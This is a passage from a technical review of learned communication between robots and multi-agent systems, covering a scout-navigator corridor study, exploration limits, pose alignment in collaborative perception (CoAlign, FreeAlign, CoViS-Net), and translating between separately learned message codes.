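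*CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with two simulated robot arms. One arm picks up a box with a coloured marker that the second arm can hardly see, and the second arm has to put the box in the tray of the same colour. A frozen pretrained model processes each arm's pictures, and a small trainable network turns the result into a 64-number message. The arms succeeded 76.0% of the time with messages, and 1.3% of the time when every message was zero throughout training and testing.

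That gap overstates how much knowing the colour helps. An arm that placed the box in a random tray would be right one time in three, so the arms without messages must mostly have failed before colour mattered. A fairer comparison is the best baseline without a communication channel, which succeeded 22.7% of the time. In a different task, where both arms could use an overhead camera, removing the messages made no measurable difference.

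The arms learned from demonstrations, so someone had to supply a correct action for every step. Wang and colleagues wanted a receiver that could learn from only a measure of how well the team did.

### The same channel with different contents

To isolate the effect of content, Wang and colleagues gave every message the same delay, attached position, receiver design and training budget, and padded short messages with zeros. The contents ranged from nothing to the scout's complete observation. One message was a single bit giving the slab's true location, included to check whether the receiver could learn from a perfect message.

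In the gridworld, the receiver used attention to combine the incoming message with the navigator's own observation. Its message weights started at zero, so messages had no effect at first. Policies that received the latent vector solved the task in all five training runs. Those that received the predictor's estimate of the next latent vector solved it in four of five, and those that received the scout's full 225-cell view in three of five. None of the 15 runs with the scout's position, its planned path or an empty message succeeded.

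A rank test comparing the latent vector with the empty message gave $p = 0.004$. This is the lowest value possible with five runs each, because there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only one puts the five best runs in the first group.

The position and path messages couldn't reveal the blocked corridor because the scout never moved. Their failure confirms that the navigator couldn't succeed by guessing, but it is little evidence of how useful such messages are in general. A scout driving through the arena might reveal the blocked corridor by steering away from it.

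The gridworld training was centralised and used more than the reward. A separate network that estimated future reward received the slab's position, but the navigator's policy never did.

### Why a perfect message failed

The method stopped working when the navigator had to control its speed instead of moving from cell to cell. Wang and colleagues tried six training configurations, changing the arena, the penalty for the slab and other settings. In all six, the navigator learned to use one corridor regardless of where the slab was.

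They then sent the navigator the true hazard bit. In two runs, it chose the open corridor 44% and 53% of the time, compared with 51% without a message. A better encoder couldn't have helped, because the navigator was already receiving the correct bit.

The navigator had never tried the other corridor. It explored by adding random noise to its speed commands, and when Wang and colleagues tested a trained navigator with about the usual amount of noise, it entered the other corridor in 0 of 128 episodes. A robot can't learn to take a route in response to a message if it never tries that route.

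The geometry explains why. The navigator starts 1.25 metres to the side of each corridor's centre, and a full sideways command of 1 moves it 0.05 metres per step. It has about 30 steps before it reaches the barrier, so its sideways command must average

$$d = \frac{1.25}{0.05 \times 30} = 0.833.$$

If the noise in each command is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $N$ steps has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The required average therefore lies

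$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.833 \times \sqrt{30}}{0.601} \approx 7.6$$

standard deviations from zero. The probability of exceeding this by chance is around $10^{-14}$, so a billion approaches would almost certainly include no success. The real odds were worse, because the trained navigator was already steering towards the opposite corridor, which roughly doubles the distance.

In the gridworld, one action moves the navigator a whole cell, so choosing a corridor takes a single random draw and every batch of training episodes includes both routes. The difficulty comes from having to draw noise in the same direction many times in a row. If one draw set the sideways command for the whole approach, $z$ would be 1.4 and the probability about 8%.

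The navigator did respond to the hazard bit, which is positive listening, but the bit did not improve its choice of route. Flipping the bit shifted the average sideways command by 2.69 standard deviations and cut success from 100% to 41%, yet the robot still entered the same corridor every time. A corruption test that measured only whether the robot reached its goal would have suggested that the bit was helping it choose a route.

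#### Testing the formula

Wang and colleagues checked the formula on a simpler task with separate code. A point moves along a corridor and receives a one-bit message saying which side is safe. To reach that side, it must keep its average sideways command above $d$ for the first $N$ steps. They tried 48 combinations of $d$, $N$ and $\sigma$, with five runs for each of three kinds of training, for 720 runs.

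Of these, 240 used ordinary noisy commands and so tested the formula. The success rate fell from 100% at low $z$ to zero at high $z$, with the midpoint near 4.2. Settings with similar $z$ gave similar results even when $N$ differed by a factor of six. The other 480 runs were controls. Agents that drew a side once per episode solved every setting the researchers tried up to $z = 18.3$, and agents with an uninformative message stayed at chance.

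The midpoint doesn't apply to every training setup. With a simpler optimiser, increasing the learning rate raised the highest $z$ at which most runs succeeded from 3.1 to 5.8. The formula is useful for identifying tasks at risk of failure, which a value of 7.6 clearly indicates, but it can't settle cases near the boundary.

#### Choosing the route once

Adding more noise made the navigator too clumsy to drive. It reached its goal in only 11% of episodes when the noise was large enough, and steady enough over time, to take it into the other corridor in 16%. Restricting the extra noise to the first 40 steps preserved more of its skill. But Wang and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic explanation based on a single run, that the other 560 steps kept reinforcing whichever route it had already taken.

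The approach that worked separates choosing a corridor from driving to it. A small network called the route head reads the message at the second step and picks one of the two corridors for the rest of the episode. It starts with equal probabilities, so it tries both corridors often early in training. A separately trained, frozen controller then drives to the chosen corridor using the navigator's own camera, and always enters the corridor it is given.

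The latent vector worked less well when the head chose more often. In a separate set of runs, it led to the open corridor 99.4% of the time when the head chose once per episode, 92.0% when it chose every 30 steps, and 76.8% when it chose at every step. The true hazard bit still gave 92.9% with a choice at every step, so the latent vector matches a perfect message only when the decision is easy to learn.

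Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, found a related benefit in robot manipulation, where policies that chose several actions at a time explored better. In one comparison, though, chunking performed poorly until the researchers also trained the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour. The frozen controller plays a similar role for the navigator by ensuring that a long commitment produces sensible driving.

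The remedy also makes the learning problem much smaller. The receiver now chooses once between two options and then gets a reward, as in the two-state game, but with the sender fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not end-to-end multi-agent learning.

### Choosing a corridor from camera pictures

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in the rendered simulation with the route head in place. The table shows how often the head chose the open corridor over the last 500 of 6,000 training episodes, with standard deviations across runs.

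| What the scout sent, besides its attached position | Runs | Correct corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 5 | 0.997 ± 0.006 |
| Predicted next latent vector | 3 | 0.995 ± 0.005 |
| True hazard bit | 5 | 0.988 ± 0.006 |
| Raw image | 3 | 0.819 ± 0.230 |
| Its position | 3 | 0.484 ± 0.005 |
| Its planned path | 3 | 0.477 ± 0.018 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0.496 ± 0.020 |

These figures come from a head that still chose corridors partly at random. When it always took the corridor it ranked highest, the latent vector and the ground truth both gave a perfect score, so the latent vector was not really the better message.

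The raw image is 186 times as wide as the other messages and seems to have been harder to learn from, but the difference in average is far from significant. Its low average comes from one failed run out of three, while the other two finished near 0.95. If one of the eight runs with either message failed at random, the chance that it would be a raw-image run is 3/8, which is the $p = 0.375$ that Wang and colleagues report.

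The comparison also favours the short message for reasons that have little to do with content. The head has a single hidden layer of 64 units, so its first layer needs about 4,200 weights for the short message's 66 inputs and about 787,000 for the raw-image version's 12,290. Both versions trained for 6,000 episodes at the same learning rate, but the encoder had already learned from 204,800 pictures. A fairer test would give the raw image a convolutional receiver and tune its learning rate.

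A near-perfect score may not require a good encoder either. The scout stands still in one arena, so its picture should have essentially two versions, one for each position of the slab. If an encoder gives them clearly different vectors, $z_A$ and $z_B$, a receiver can tell them apart by checking which vector the message is closer to. Even a frozen network with random weights might produce such vectors. Wang and colleagues don't report that control, and they claim that the latent vector is sufficient, not that it is necessary. They suggest testing it on richer decisions, such as a choice among several corridors.

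### Replacing the messages

To check that the trained heads relied on the message, Wang and colleagues corrupted it in several ways and ran 256 episodes with each type of corruption. The scores below are averages over three heads trained on the latent vector.

| Message at test time | Correct corridor |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 |
| Latent vector replaced with zeros | 0.507 |
| Latent vector and position replaced with zeros | 0.520 |
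| Message from another episode running in parallel | 0.492 |
| Latent vector replaced with noise of similar size | 0.458 |

Replacing the message with one from another episode is the most convincing of these tests, because the head had seen such vectors in training. These messages describe the wrong corridor half the time, and accuracy fell to about half. The head's unfamiliarity with zeros, which Lowe and colleagues warned about, therefore can't explain the whole effect.

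Still, the result was almost guaranteed, because the route head receives only the message and could not have chosen correctly without using it.

The gridworld navigators also had their own observations, so corrupting the message would not necessarily have hurt them. It ruined 10 of the 12 successful policies. The other two had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if they saw the slab, so they didn't need the scout. Their high scores alone would not have revealed this.

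### A test with a real camera

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an encoder trained in simulation works on a physical robot's camera. They used a part of the camera image that covered 32 degrees, compared with 82.3 degrees in the simulation, so they trained a new encoder for the narrower view. They also varied the appearance of floors and walls during training.

They first trained a linear hazard probe on simulated latent vectors. On real pictures, it scored one with a hazard above one without 96.4% of the time, but its cut-off was so badly placed that its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They then retrained the probe on 53 real pictures. On 34 new hazard placements, under two kinds of lighting, the retrained probe was right in all 102 decisions.

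The decisions are not fully independent, because several came from each placement. Counting placements instead of decisions lowers the 95% confidence bound on the accuracy from 0.964 to 0.90. The task was also easy, since a simple rule that measured how much red was in the picture made no mistakes either.

The robot did not drive during this test, and no navigator received a message. The controller tended to push its speed commands to their limits, and Wang and colleagues could not certify it as safe. The first probe's failure suggests that, in a complete system, a route head trained on simulated vectors might also have a misplaced cut-off, which would make it send the navigator to the same corridor whatever the scout saw. Correcting the probe took labelled pictures, but the method is supposed to need only reward.

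### What the attached position contributes

Wang and colleagues attached the scout's relative position because they had found the latent vector "spatially unusable without it". They give no scores for the earlier version that lacked the position.

The main experiment can't confirm the claim. When the message contained only the attached position, the head chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% when the whole message was zero, so the position alone carries no information about the route. Testing whether the latent vector needs the position would require sending the latent vector alone. None of the reported conditions does this, and none of the corruption tests removes the position while leaving the latent vector intact.

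In this arena the position is probably unnecessary. As long as the scout always views the barrier from the same place, a slab on the left of its image always corresponds to the same corridor. The route head can learn that association directly, without computing any locations. Its output is a label for one of two corridors, which doesn't depend on the direction the navigator faces. The controller does the rest using the navigator's own camera. Neither robot ever converts a location from the scout's frame to the navigator's.

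Such a conversion would need the scout's heading, which the scout doesn't send, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which axes the two position numbers use. If these are map axes, a receiver would also need its own heading to use them, and the route head doesn't receive that. This may not matter in the gridworld, where the robots seem to share compass directions and the five actions are probably four moves and a wait. The robots in the rendered simulation can turn, so a moving scout's heading would matter there.

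The simulator tracks both robots and attaches the two position numbers to each message it delivers. Physical robots would have to locate each other, and Wang and colleagues present their method as an alternative to tracking with overhead cameras. Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov (2026), in *One Future, Every Robot*, avoid conversion by giving every simulated robot its position and velocity in a shared world frame, which assumes that localisation is already solved.

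A small change to the arena would make the attached position matter. Suppose the scout stood on the navigator's side of the barrier in half of the episodes and on the far side in the other half, always facing the barrier. A slab on the left of its picture would then indicate one corridor when seen from the near side and the other when seen from the far side. If the two sides looked alike, the navigator could not interpret the latent vector without the attached position. If the scout could also turn, the navigator would need the scout's heading too.

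## Receivers that must work out where the sender is

Self-driving vehicles that share what they see already broadcast their measured pose (position and heading) along with features computed from their sensors. The receiver uses both vehicles' poses to convert the features to its own frame of reference. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) used such messages to detect road users that were hidden from a vehicle or too far away for its own sensors.

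### Moving a grid of features

The message in these systems is a grid laid over the ground around the sender, like a map seen from above, with a short list of learned numbers in each cell. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each vehicle's encoder turns its sensor data into a feature grid.
2. The receiver rotates and shifts every incoming grid, using the sender's pose and its own.
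3. A fusion network combines the aligned grids with the receiver's grid.
4. A decoder draws a box around each object it detects.

For step 2, a program can take each of the receiver's cells, use the change-of-frame formula in reverse to find the same spot in the sender's grid, and copy the features from there. In the earlier hazard example, the receiver's cell 4 ahead and 2 to the left would get the features from the sender's cell 2 ahead and 1 to the left. This method works whatever the features mean. The program couldn't do this with a 64-number latent vector, because none of those numbers belongs to a known place on the ground.

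The rotation moves cells but doesn't change their contents. Features that encode a car pointing away from the sender still encode that after the move, even if the car is pointing at the receiver. A sender can avoid this by finding out the receiver's pose first and rotating its own raw laser measurements before encoding them. Lu and colleagues note that this order gives higher accuracy, which they attribute to the coarseness of the grid. However, the sender then has to run its encoder again for every receiver.

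A grid also makes it easy to send less data. The sender in *Where2comm* (2022) computes a confidence map of its surroundings and uses it to choose which parts of the grid to send.

These systems learn from labelled recordings, not from reward. The loss compares the decoder's predicted bounding boxes with the true ones, so the training signal includes the correct location of every object.

### When the measured pose is wrong

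Lu and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' positions and headings and measured how well several methods detected objects. The table gives results on OPV2V, a set of simulated driving scenes. The score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. A detection counts only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area they cover together. The column labels give the standard deviations of the position and heading errors.

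| Method | No error | 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.4 m, 0.4° | 0.6 m, 0.6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Sharing finished boxes | 0.907 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.239 |
| V2VNet | 0.740 | 0.686 | 0.586 | 0.504 |
| CoAlign without pose correction | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.799 | 0.768 |
| CoAlign | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.868 |

Small errors matter because the test is strict. For a car two metres wide, shifting an otherwise perfect predicted box 36 centimetres to one side makes the detection fail. A heading error of 0.6° alone shifts an object 50 metres from the sender by half a metre.

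Vehicles that shared their final bounding boxes did much better than a lone vehicle when the poses were exact, but much worse than one with pose errors of only 0.2 metres and 0.2°. V2VNet also fell below the lone vehicle, but it uses a different detector, so that comparison is less direct. Lu and colleagues trained all the methods with pose errors of 0.2 metres and 0.2°, so the networks' training included at least some misplaced features.

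Lu and colleagues' method, CoAlign, uses detected objects as landmarks. Each vehicle sends its measured pose, its boxes and its feature grid. The receiver groups boxes that lie close together on the map and treats each group as one object. It then adjusts the poses of the senders and objects until the boxes agree as well as possible, giving less weight to uncertain boxes. If a sender reports every parked car half a metre north of where the receiver sees it, the sender's position is probably off by half a metre. Since a box has a position and a heading, even one shared car can in principle determine all three numbers of the relative pose.

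This cut the median error in relative pose by three quarters. The table also shows that CoAlign's fusion network outperformed a vehicle working alone even without correction, because it combines features at several resolutions and the coarser ones are less affected by misplacement.

CoAlign's advantage was much smaller on DAIR-V2X, which was recorded on real roads with one vehicle and one roadside unit. With exact poses, CoAlign scored 0.604, against 0.583 for DiscoNet, the best of the other methods. With the largest errors, the scores were 0.570 and 0.566. The lead nearly disappeared, although Lu and colleagues write that it grows with the noise on all three of their datasets.

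They also write that CoAlign can handle arbitrary pose errors. That seems too strong, because the receiver matches boxes by how close they are on the map, and a large enough error would make it group the wrong cars. *Self-Localized Collaborative Perception* (2024) similarly objects that correction methods in general can fix only minor errors, because they start from a nearly correct pose.

#### Matching the layout of objects

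*Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presents FreeAlign, a method that does not need a measured pose. It relies on the distance between two objects being the same for every observer.

Suppose a sender detects three objects that are 5, 12 and 13 metres apart. The receiver detects six objects, and only three of them are spaced this way. The receiver can tell which object is which, and the rotation and shift that line up the two triangles give the sender's relative pose. Real detections are noisy and some distances match by accident, so FreeAlign uses a neural network to describe each pair of objects by the distance between them and the pair's place in the wider layout. It then searches for the largest group of objects that matches in both views.

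The same search removes the need for a shared clock. The receiver compares the sender's objects with several of its own recent observations and takes the time of the best match as the time of the sender's observation. If no match includes enough objects, the receiver discards the message.

Lei and colleagues report that detection with FreeAlign is comparable to detection with precise localisation and clocks. The method needs several objects that both vehicles can see, in a layout that isn't repetitive. A row of cars parked at equal intervals, for example, would match itself in several positions.

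### Estimating pose from image codes

Indoor robots often lack satellite positioning. In *CoViS-Net*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate relative pose from the image codes that robots exchange. Each robot encodes its camera image with DINOv2, a vision model whose weights are frozen, and broadcasts the code. The receiver's pose network takes in that code and the receiver's own, and outputs the sender's position and heading in the receiver's frame. Another network combines all the codes and pose estimates into a top-down map of the surroundings, centred on the receiver.

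The training is supervised. Blumenkamp and colleagues rendered pictures from 3D scans of 800 buildings, mostly for training, and a simulator supplied the true poses and maps. Many of the pairs of pictures showed different rooms, where no network could do much better than guess, so they had the network also estimate its own uncertainty. If the true value is $\mu$ and the network outputs an estimate $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the loss is

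$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}\right).$$

When an estimate is 1 metre off, the loss is 47.7 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, 0.5 if it predicted 1 metre, and 2.3 if it predicted 10 metres. The network therefore minimises its loss by predicting a standard deviation that matches its typical error. A receiver that can't tell two situations apart can learn to show that its estimate is unreliable by predicting a larger standard deviation.

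#### How accurate the estimates are

On pictures from real robots, the best version had a median error of 33 centimetres and 5.8° when the two views overlapped, and 97 centimetres and 7.9° when they didn't.

The robots in this test were never more than 2 metres apart, which makes the position error less impressive. A network that always placed the sender where the receiver stood would never be off by more than 2 metres. Two weak versions of the network, which sent one vector for the whole picture, had errors of 122 and 135 centimetres on the same pairs. The heading estimates are much better evidence that the network had learned something about rooms. Walls usually meet at right angles, so even a view of a bare wall reveals a good deal about which way the camera faces.

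The label "non-overlapping" is also loose. Blumenkamp and colleagues applied it whenever two robots' headings differed by more than the camera's field of view. Robots facing each other across a room would count as non-overlapping, although both can see the floor between them and probably each other.

Discarding the estimates with high stated uncertainty reduced the median error for non-overlapping views from 97 to 61 centimetres.

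#### The size and shape of the code

These codes are large. The most accurate version divides the picture into 256 patches with 48 numbers each. That makes 12,288 numbers, the same number as in the raw camera frame that *Latent Telepathy* considered infeasible to send. The version that ran on the robots has 128 patches with 24 numbers each, or 3,072 in total.

Keeping the patches separate seems to make the receiver's estimates more accurate. In simulation, the 128-patch version had median errors of 50 centimetres in position and 9.5° in heading. A version that sent the same 3,072 numbers as one vector had median errors of 144 centimetres and 89.9°, and that heading error is about what random guessing would give. Part of this must be a training failure, because a single vector of only 348 numbers reached 84 centimetres and 11.7°. Still, every version with patches had a position error of 51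 centimetres or less. With patches, the receiver can compare parts of the sender's view with parts of its own, whereas a sender using one vector has to summarise the whole scene without knowing which part will help.

#### Following a leader

Blumenkamp and colleagues then had two wheeled robots follow a third, each at a fixed distance and orientation relative to it. The robots exchanged codes 15 times a second over their own wireless network and computed everything on board. One follower's median errors were 48 centimetres and 5.3°, and the other's were 26 centimetres and 5.4°. The system also ran with a four-legged robot as leader, and outdoors, where its distance estimates were less reliable.

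A hand-written controller turned the pose estimates into movement and switched off position control when they were too uncertain. The robots therefore didn't have to learn from reward how to act on a code from another viewpoint.

### Directions without an explicit pose

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had worked without a pose estimate. In *See What the Robot Can't See* (Blumenkamp, Li and colleagues, 2022), fixed cameras help a robot find a target hidden behind obstacles, and neither the cameras nor the robot receives any positions.

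Each camera sees all the way around itself. Its encoder turns the picture into 32 numbers and sends them to every camera within range, including one mounted on the robot. If $z_i$ is camera $i$'s own code, a layer of the network computes

$$z_i' = \sigma\Big(z_i W_1 + \sum_j z_j W_2\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the cameras in range, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A final network turns the result into a score for each direction, which estimates how much a move that way would shorten or lengthen the remaining path to the target. The robot then picks a direction at random, with a strong preference for good scores.

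The network multiplies all the neighbours' codes by the same matrix before adding them up. If two cameras swapped messages, the sum would be the same, so every code has to include some clue to where its own camera stands. Blumenkamp and colleagues write that each camera must implicitly learn to estimate its neighbours' relative poses. They didn't probe the network for those poses, and they don't say whether the cameras all had the same heading. If so, the network only had to correct for position. In the real arena, blue blocks marked the cameras, so the robot could also see where they were, but not which camera had sent which code.

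Training again used labels. A path planner with access to the full map computed the true path lengths for 40,000 simulated layouts, and the network learned to predict them for every camera as well as for the robot.

The table shows results on new layouts in which the robot couldn't see the target from its starting point. The path-weighted score for a successful run is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run scores zero.

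| Communication range | Success, small arena | Path-weighted | Success, large arena | Path-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 0.719 | 61.9% | 0.492 |
| 2 m | 100% | 0.925 | 83.3% | 0.742 |
| 4 m | 98.1% | 0.912 | 90.5% | 0.804 |
| Unlimited | 96.2% | 0.880 | 95.2% | 0.853 |

In the small arena's 52 trials, the three ranges with communication differed by at most two successes. In the large arena's 42 trials, the robot reached the target 26 times without messages and 40 times with unlimited communication range. The large arena had 13 cameras, while the training layouts had 7, so the network had learned something more general than a fixed arrangement.

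#### From simulation to a real arena

To use real cameras, Blumenkamp and colleagues trained a second encoder to map each real image to the code that the original encoder produced for the matching simulated image. The real robot reached the target in 66 of 69 runs. Its routes were poor, with a path-weighted score of 0.574, partly because it oscillated as it drove. The researchers did not test the real robot without messages.

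In arrangements where no camera could see the target, the robot failed to find it. When one camera was moved to a place with a view of the target, the robot drove there. This is good evidence that the robot relied on the messages, and it handled the change in the camera's position. Turning a camera on the spot would have tested whether the network could also handle a change of heading.

The system runs without position data, but the researchers needed a lot of it during development. Their path planner used the exact layout, and they measured the real arena with a motion-capture system to build a matching simulation.

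### A shared map from known starting poses

The agents in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* search a maze for a hidden target. Each has a forward-facing camera and readings of its own speed and turn rate, and they can exchange messages only when they are close together. Each agent tracks its own pose and draws what it sees on a map, rather than estimating a teammate's pose from a message.

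#### Keeping track of position

An agent that knows its starting pose can update it by adding up its movements. With position $r_t$, heading $\theta_t$, velocity $v_t$ in the agent's own frame and turning rate $\omega_t$,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t\,\Delta t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t + R(\theta_t)\,v_t\,\Delta t.$$

An agent that starts at (0, 0) facing east, moves 2 forward, turns left and moves 3 forward ends up at (2, 3). Errors also add up along the way. If the agent's heading estimate is 5° off, every 10 metres of travel adds about 0.9 metres of error to its position estimate.

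A recurrent network learns to do this sum. Some of its units became active at points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the maze, as grid cells do in the brains of mammals. The network was trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which a formula computes from the agent's true position and heading. This is spatial supervision, even though the targets aren't coordinates and the paper says that the pattern emerged without explicit spatial supervision.

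A separate network turns each camera picture into an overhead view. The agent uses its estimated pose to add this view to its map.

The agents share an origin and axes from the first step because, according to the supplement, the network begins with the known starting poses of both the agent and its partner in an absolute frame. "Wall at (12, 7)" therefore refers to the same wall for every agent. In each message, an agent broadcasts its map and current position. The receiver merges the maps cell by cell, preferring newer and more confident entries, and doesn't need to rotate them first.

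#### Choosing what the partner needs

The training objective for messages is to minimise

$$-I(m; O_j' \mid S_j) + \beta\, I(S_i; m),$$

where $m$ is the message, $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sender's and receiver's current states, and $O_j'$ is what the receiver will observe next. The second term is the familiar charge for information. The first rewards only information that the receiver lacks. A report of a dead end is valuable to a partner who is about to enter it, and worthless to one whose map already shows it.

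The network in the supplement doesn't fully implement this. Its decoder rebuilds a map from the message alone, without the receiver's current map, so it can't discount what the receiver already knows. A separate rule decides when to send, and its inputs describe only the sender's situation: how much it has explored, how confident its map is, how many messages it has left, and whether it is at a junction, in a corridor, in the open or in a dead end. The agents sent most often from junctions and dead ends, which the paper interprets as an implicit model of the partner's beliefs. But the type of place is a direct input to the rule, so the rule could produce the same pattern by learning to send from those places, without modelling the partner.

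#### Units that respond to the partner

Another network tracks both agents using the agent's own velocity and an estimate of the partner's velocity, based on the partner's movement across several frames. Some of its units responded to the partner's location and hardly at all to the agent's own. The paper calls them social place cells, after neurons found in bats.

Their emergence isn't surprising, because the loss directly trains the network to predict the partner's position, the partner's heading and the distance between the agents. Removing 20 units that responded to distance was a more informative test. This made distance predictions worse than removing 20 random units did, so the network relied on the distance units. The system uses the predicted distance to decide which agents are within range and to reward agents for spreading out.

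#### Success at low bit rates

At 128 bits per step, the agents found the target in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 67.6% for agents that broadcast everything. At 4 bits per step, the rates were 64.4% and 28.6%.

The gap at 128 bits could be chance if each figure is based on about 100 episodes, as the supplement suggests. The gap at 4 bits is far too large to be chance, but full broadcast is a weak baseline at that rate. A map of 64 by 64 cells takes 4,096 bits at one bit per cell, so sending it at 4 bits per step would take 1,024 steps. Any reasonable compression should do better, whether or not it is tailored to what the partner needs. The bit rates are also uncertain. The supplement describes a message of 16 four-bit numbers as 4 bits per step, but such a message is 64 bits, so the stated rate makes sense only if agents send about one message every 16 steps.

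The evidence that the messages guide behaviour is better. When the researchers replaced true messages with ones previously paired with a distractor, receivers changed course towards the false target. All of this took place in simulation, where starting poses are easy to obtain.

### What each system receives and what it learns

| System | Pose information while running | Source of the training signal | What the networks learn |
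|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | Both poses, with errors | Labelled boxes | Features and how to combine them |
| FreeAlign | None | Matching pairs of objects | Which objects are the same |
| CoViS-Net | None | True poses and maps | Relative pose and its uncertainty |
| Fixed cameras | No positions; headings unclear | Shortest paths | Directions to the target |
| Shared spatial memory | Both agents' starting poses | True poses and maps, then reward | Tracking poses, drawing maps, choosing where to search |

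CoAlign, FreeAlign and the shared memory use ordinary code for the geometry once the poses or matches are available. CoViS-Net and the fixed-camera system learn more of the geometry, but from labels computed from the true layout. None of these systems had to learn from the team's reward alone that a message describes the world from the sender's viewpoint.

They also differ in how they can fail. FreeAlign discards a message when too few objects match, and CoViS-Net can output high uncertainty. The shared memory has no comparable check on its frame of reference. If one agent started with a heading that was 90° off, its partners would merge a rotated map into their own, and because newer and more confident entries take precedence, the wrong walls could overwrite the right ones.

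## Translating between agents that learned separate codes

Robots running *CoViS-Net* can compare one another's image codes because they all use the same trained networks. Agents that train their own encoders may produce codes that can't be compared, even if they learn from the same pictures and reconstruct them equally well.

Suppose an observation contains only two values, the distance to an obstacle and the brightness of the wall behind it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent 1's encoder puts distance first, so it turns a distant obstacle in front of a dark wall into (0.9, 0.2). Agent 2's encoder puts brightness first and turns the same scene into (0.2, 0.9). Each agent's decoder has learned its own encoder's order, so both reconstruct the scene perfectly. But a receiver that learned to decode agent 1's messages would interpret agent 2's message as a nearby obstacle in front of a bright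 wall, and might brake unnecessarily.

Like any invertible matrix, the swap leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged because the decoder can undo it.

The change can also be nonlinear. An encoder could turn the code $(u, v)$ into $(u, v + u^2)$, and its decoder could recover $v$ by subtracting $u^2$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent and $u$ is symmetrically distributed around zero, no matrix applied to the original code can recover any of the $u^2$ term. So the reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that a simple translation exists.

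Discrete messages have the same freedom. An agent with ten-bit messages can reorder the bits and flip any of them, which gives $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equally good codes. An information penalty only partly narrows the choice. If every number in a continuous message has a normal prior of the same width, stretching the code changes the penalty, but swapping two numbers or reversing their signs does not.

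### Familiar partners and new ones

In Lin and colleagues' system, a receiver can learn a separate reading for each teammate, so it could understand both agents 1 and 2. But if a new agent replaces agent 2 and sends distance first, the receiver will still read distance from the second number. It would have to learn the new code from reward, as it did the old one.

This may be why agents from separate training runs did so badly together in Lo and colleagues' experiments, though unfamiliar ways of moving may also have contributed.

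Yoshida and Taniguchi also use agents that share no weights. They start from one statistical model of all the agents' observations and messages, and show that its training objective splits into a separate term for each agent:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_i(x_i \mid \mathbf{m})\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_i(m_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,P(m_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, $m_i$ is its message, and $\mathbf{m}$ is the list of all agents' messages. $Q_i$ is the agent's encoder, $P_i$ is its decoder, and $P$ is the prior. An agent can increase its own term using only its own observation and the messages it sends and receives.

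Yoshida and Taniguchi interpret the joint message as an estimate of the world's state, but their objective doesn't select a particular code. The prior gives every symbol the same probability, so an agent could relabel its symbols without changing any term in the objective, as long as all the decoders changed to match. In their digging task, the sender has 20 symbols for 16 possible locations. There are $20!/4!$, or about $10^{17}$, ways to give each location its own symbol, and the digger has to learn only the one its partner uses.

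A fixed partner can be enough for successful communication even when agents learn their messages from reward. Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the left-or-right task to reward the agents only if both chose correctly. Agents that learned messages from reward then also communicated successfully, but they learned more slowly and had lower final rewards than agents with reconstruction-based messages.

### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

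Translating between two codes without retraining the receiver requires something that both codes refer to. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) aimed to translate between learned messages, which they called neuralese, and the words people used in the same games. They treated two messages as equivalent if a receiver would draw the same conclusions about the sender's situation from both.

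Let $x_a$ be what the sender observes, $x_b$ what the receiver observes and $z$ the message. By Bayes' rule, an ideal receiver's belief about the sender's observation is

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b).$$

The cost of translating $z$ as $z'$ is the average KL divergence between the two beliefs,

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\big],$$

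taken over situations in which senders would use these messages. The best translation is the candidate with the lowest cost.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a game about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides, and "many" covers both the hexagon and another shape. The receiver has to pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small.

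The criterion translates "hexagon" as "many". A receiver that hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half instead of 1, so the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A receiver that hears "few" gives it a probability of 0, which makes the divergence infinite. Yet "few" is the only message that would guarantee that the receiver chooses the right lever. Andreas and colleagues accept this loss because they want people to form true beliefs about what the agents are communicating.

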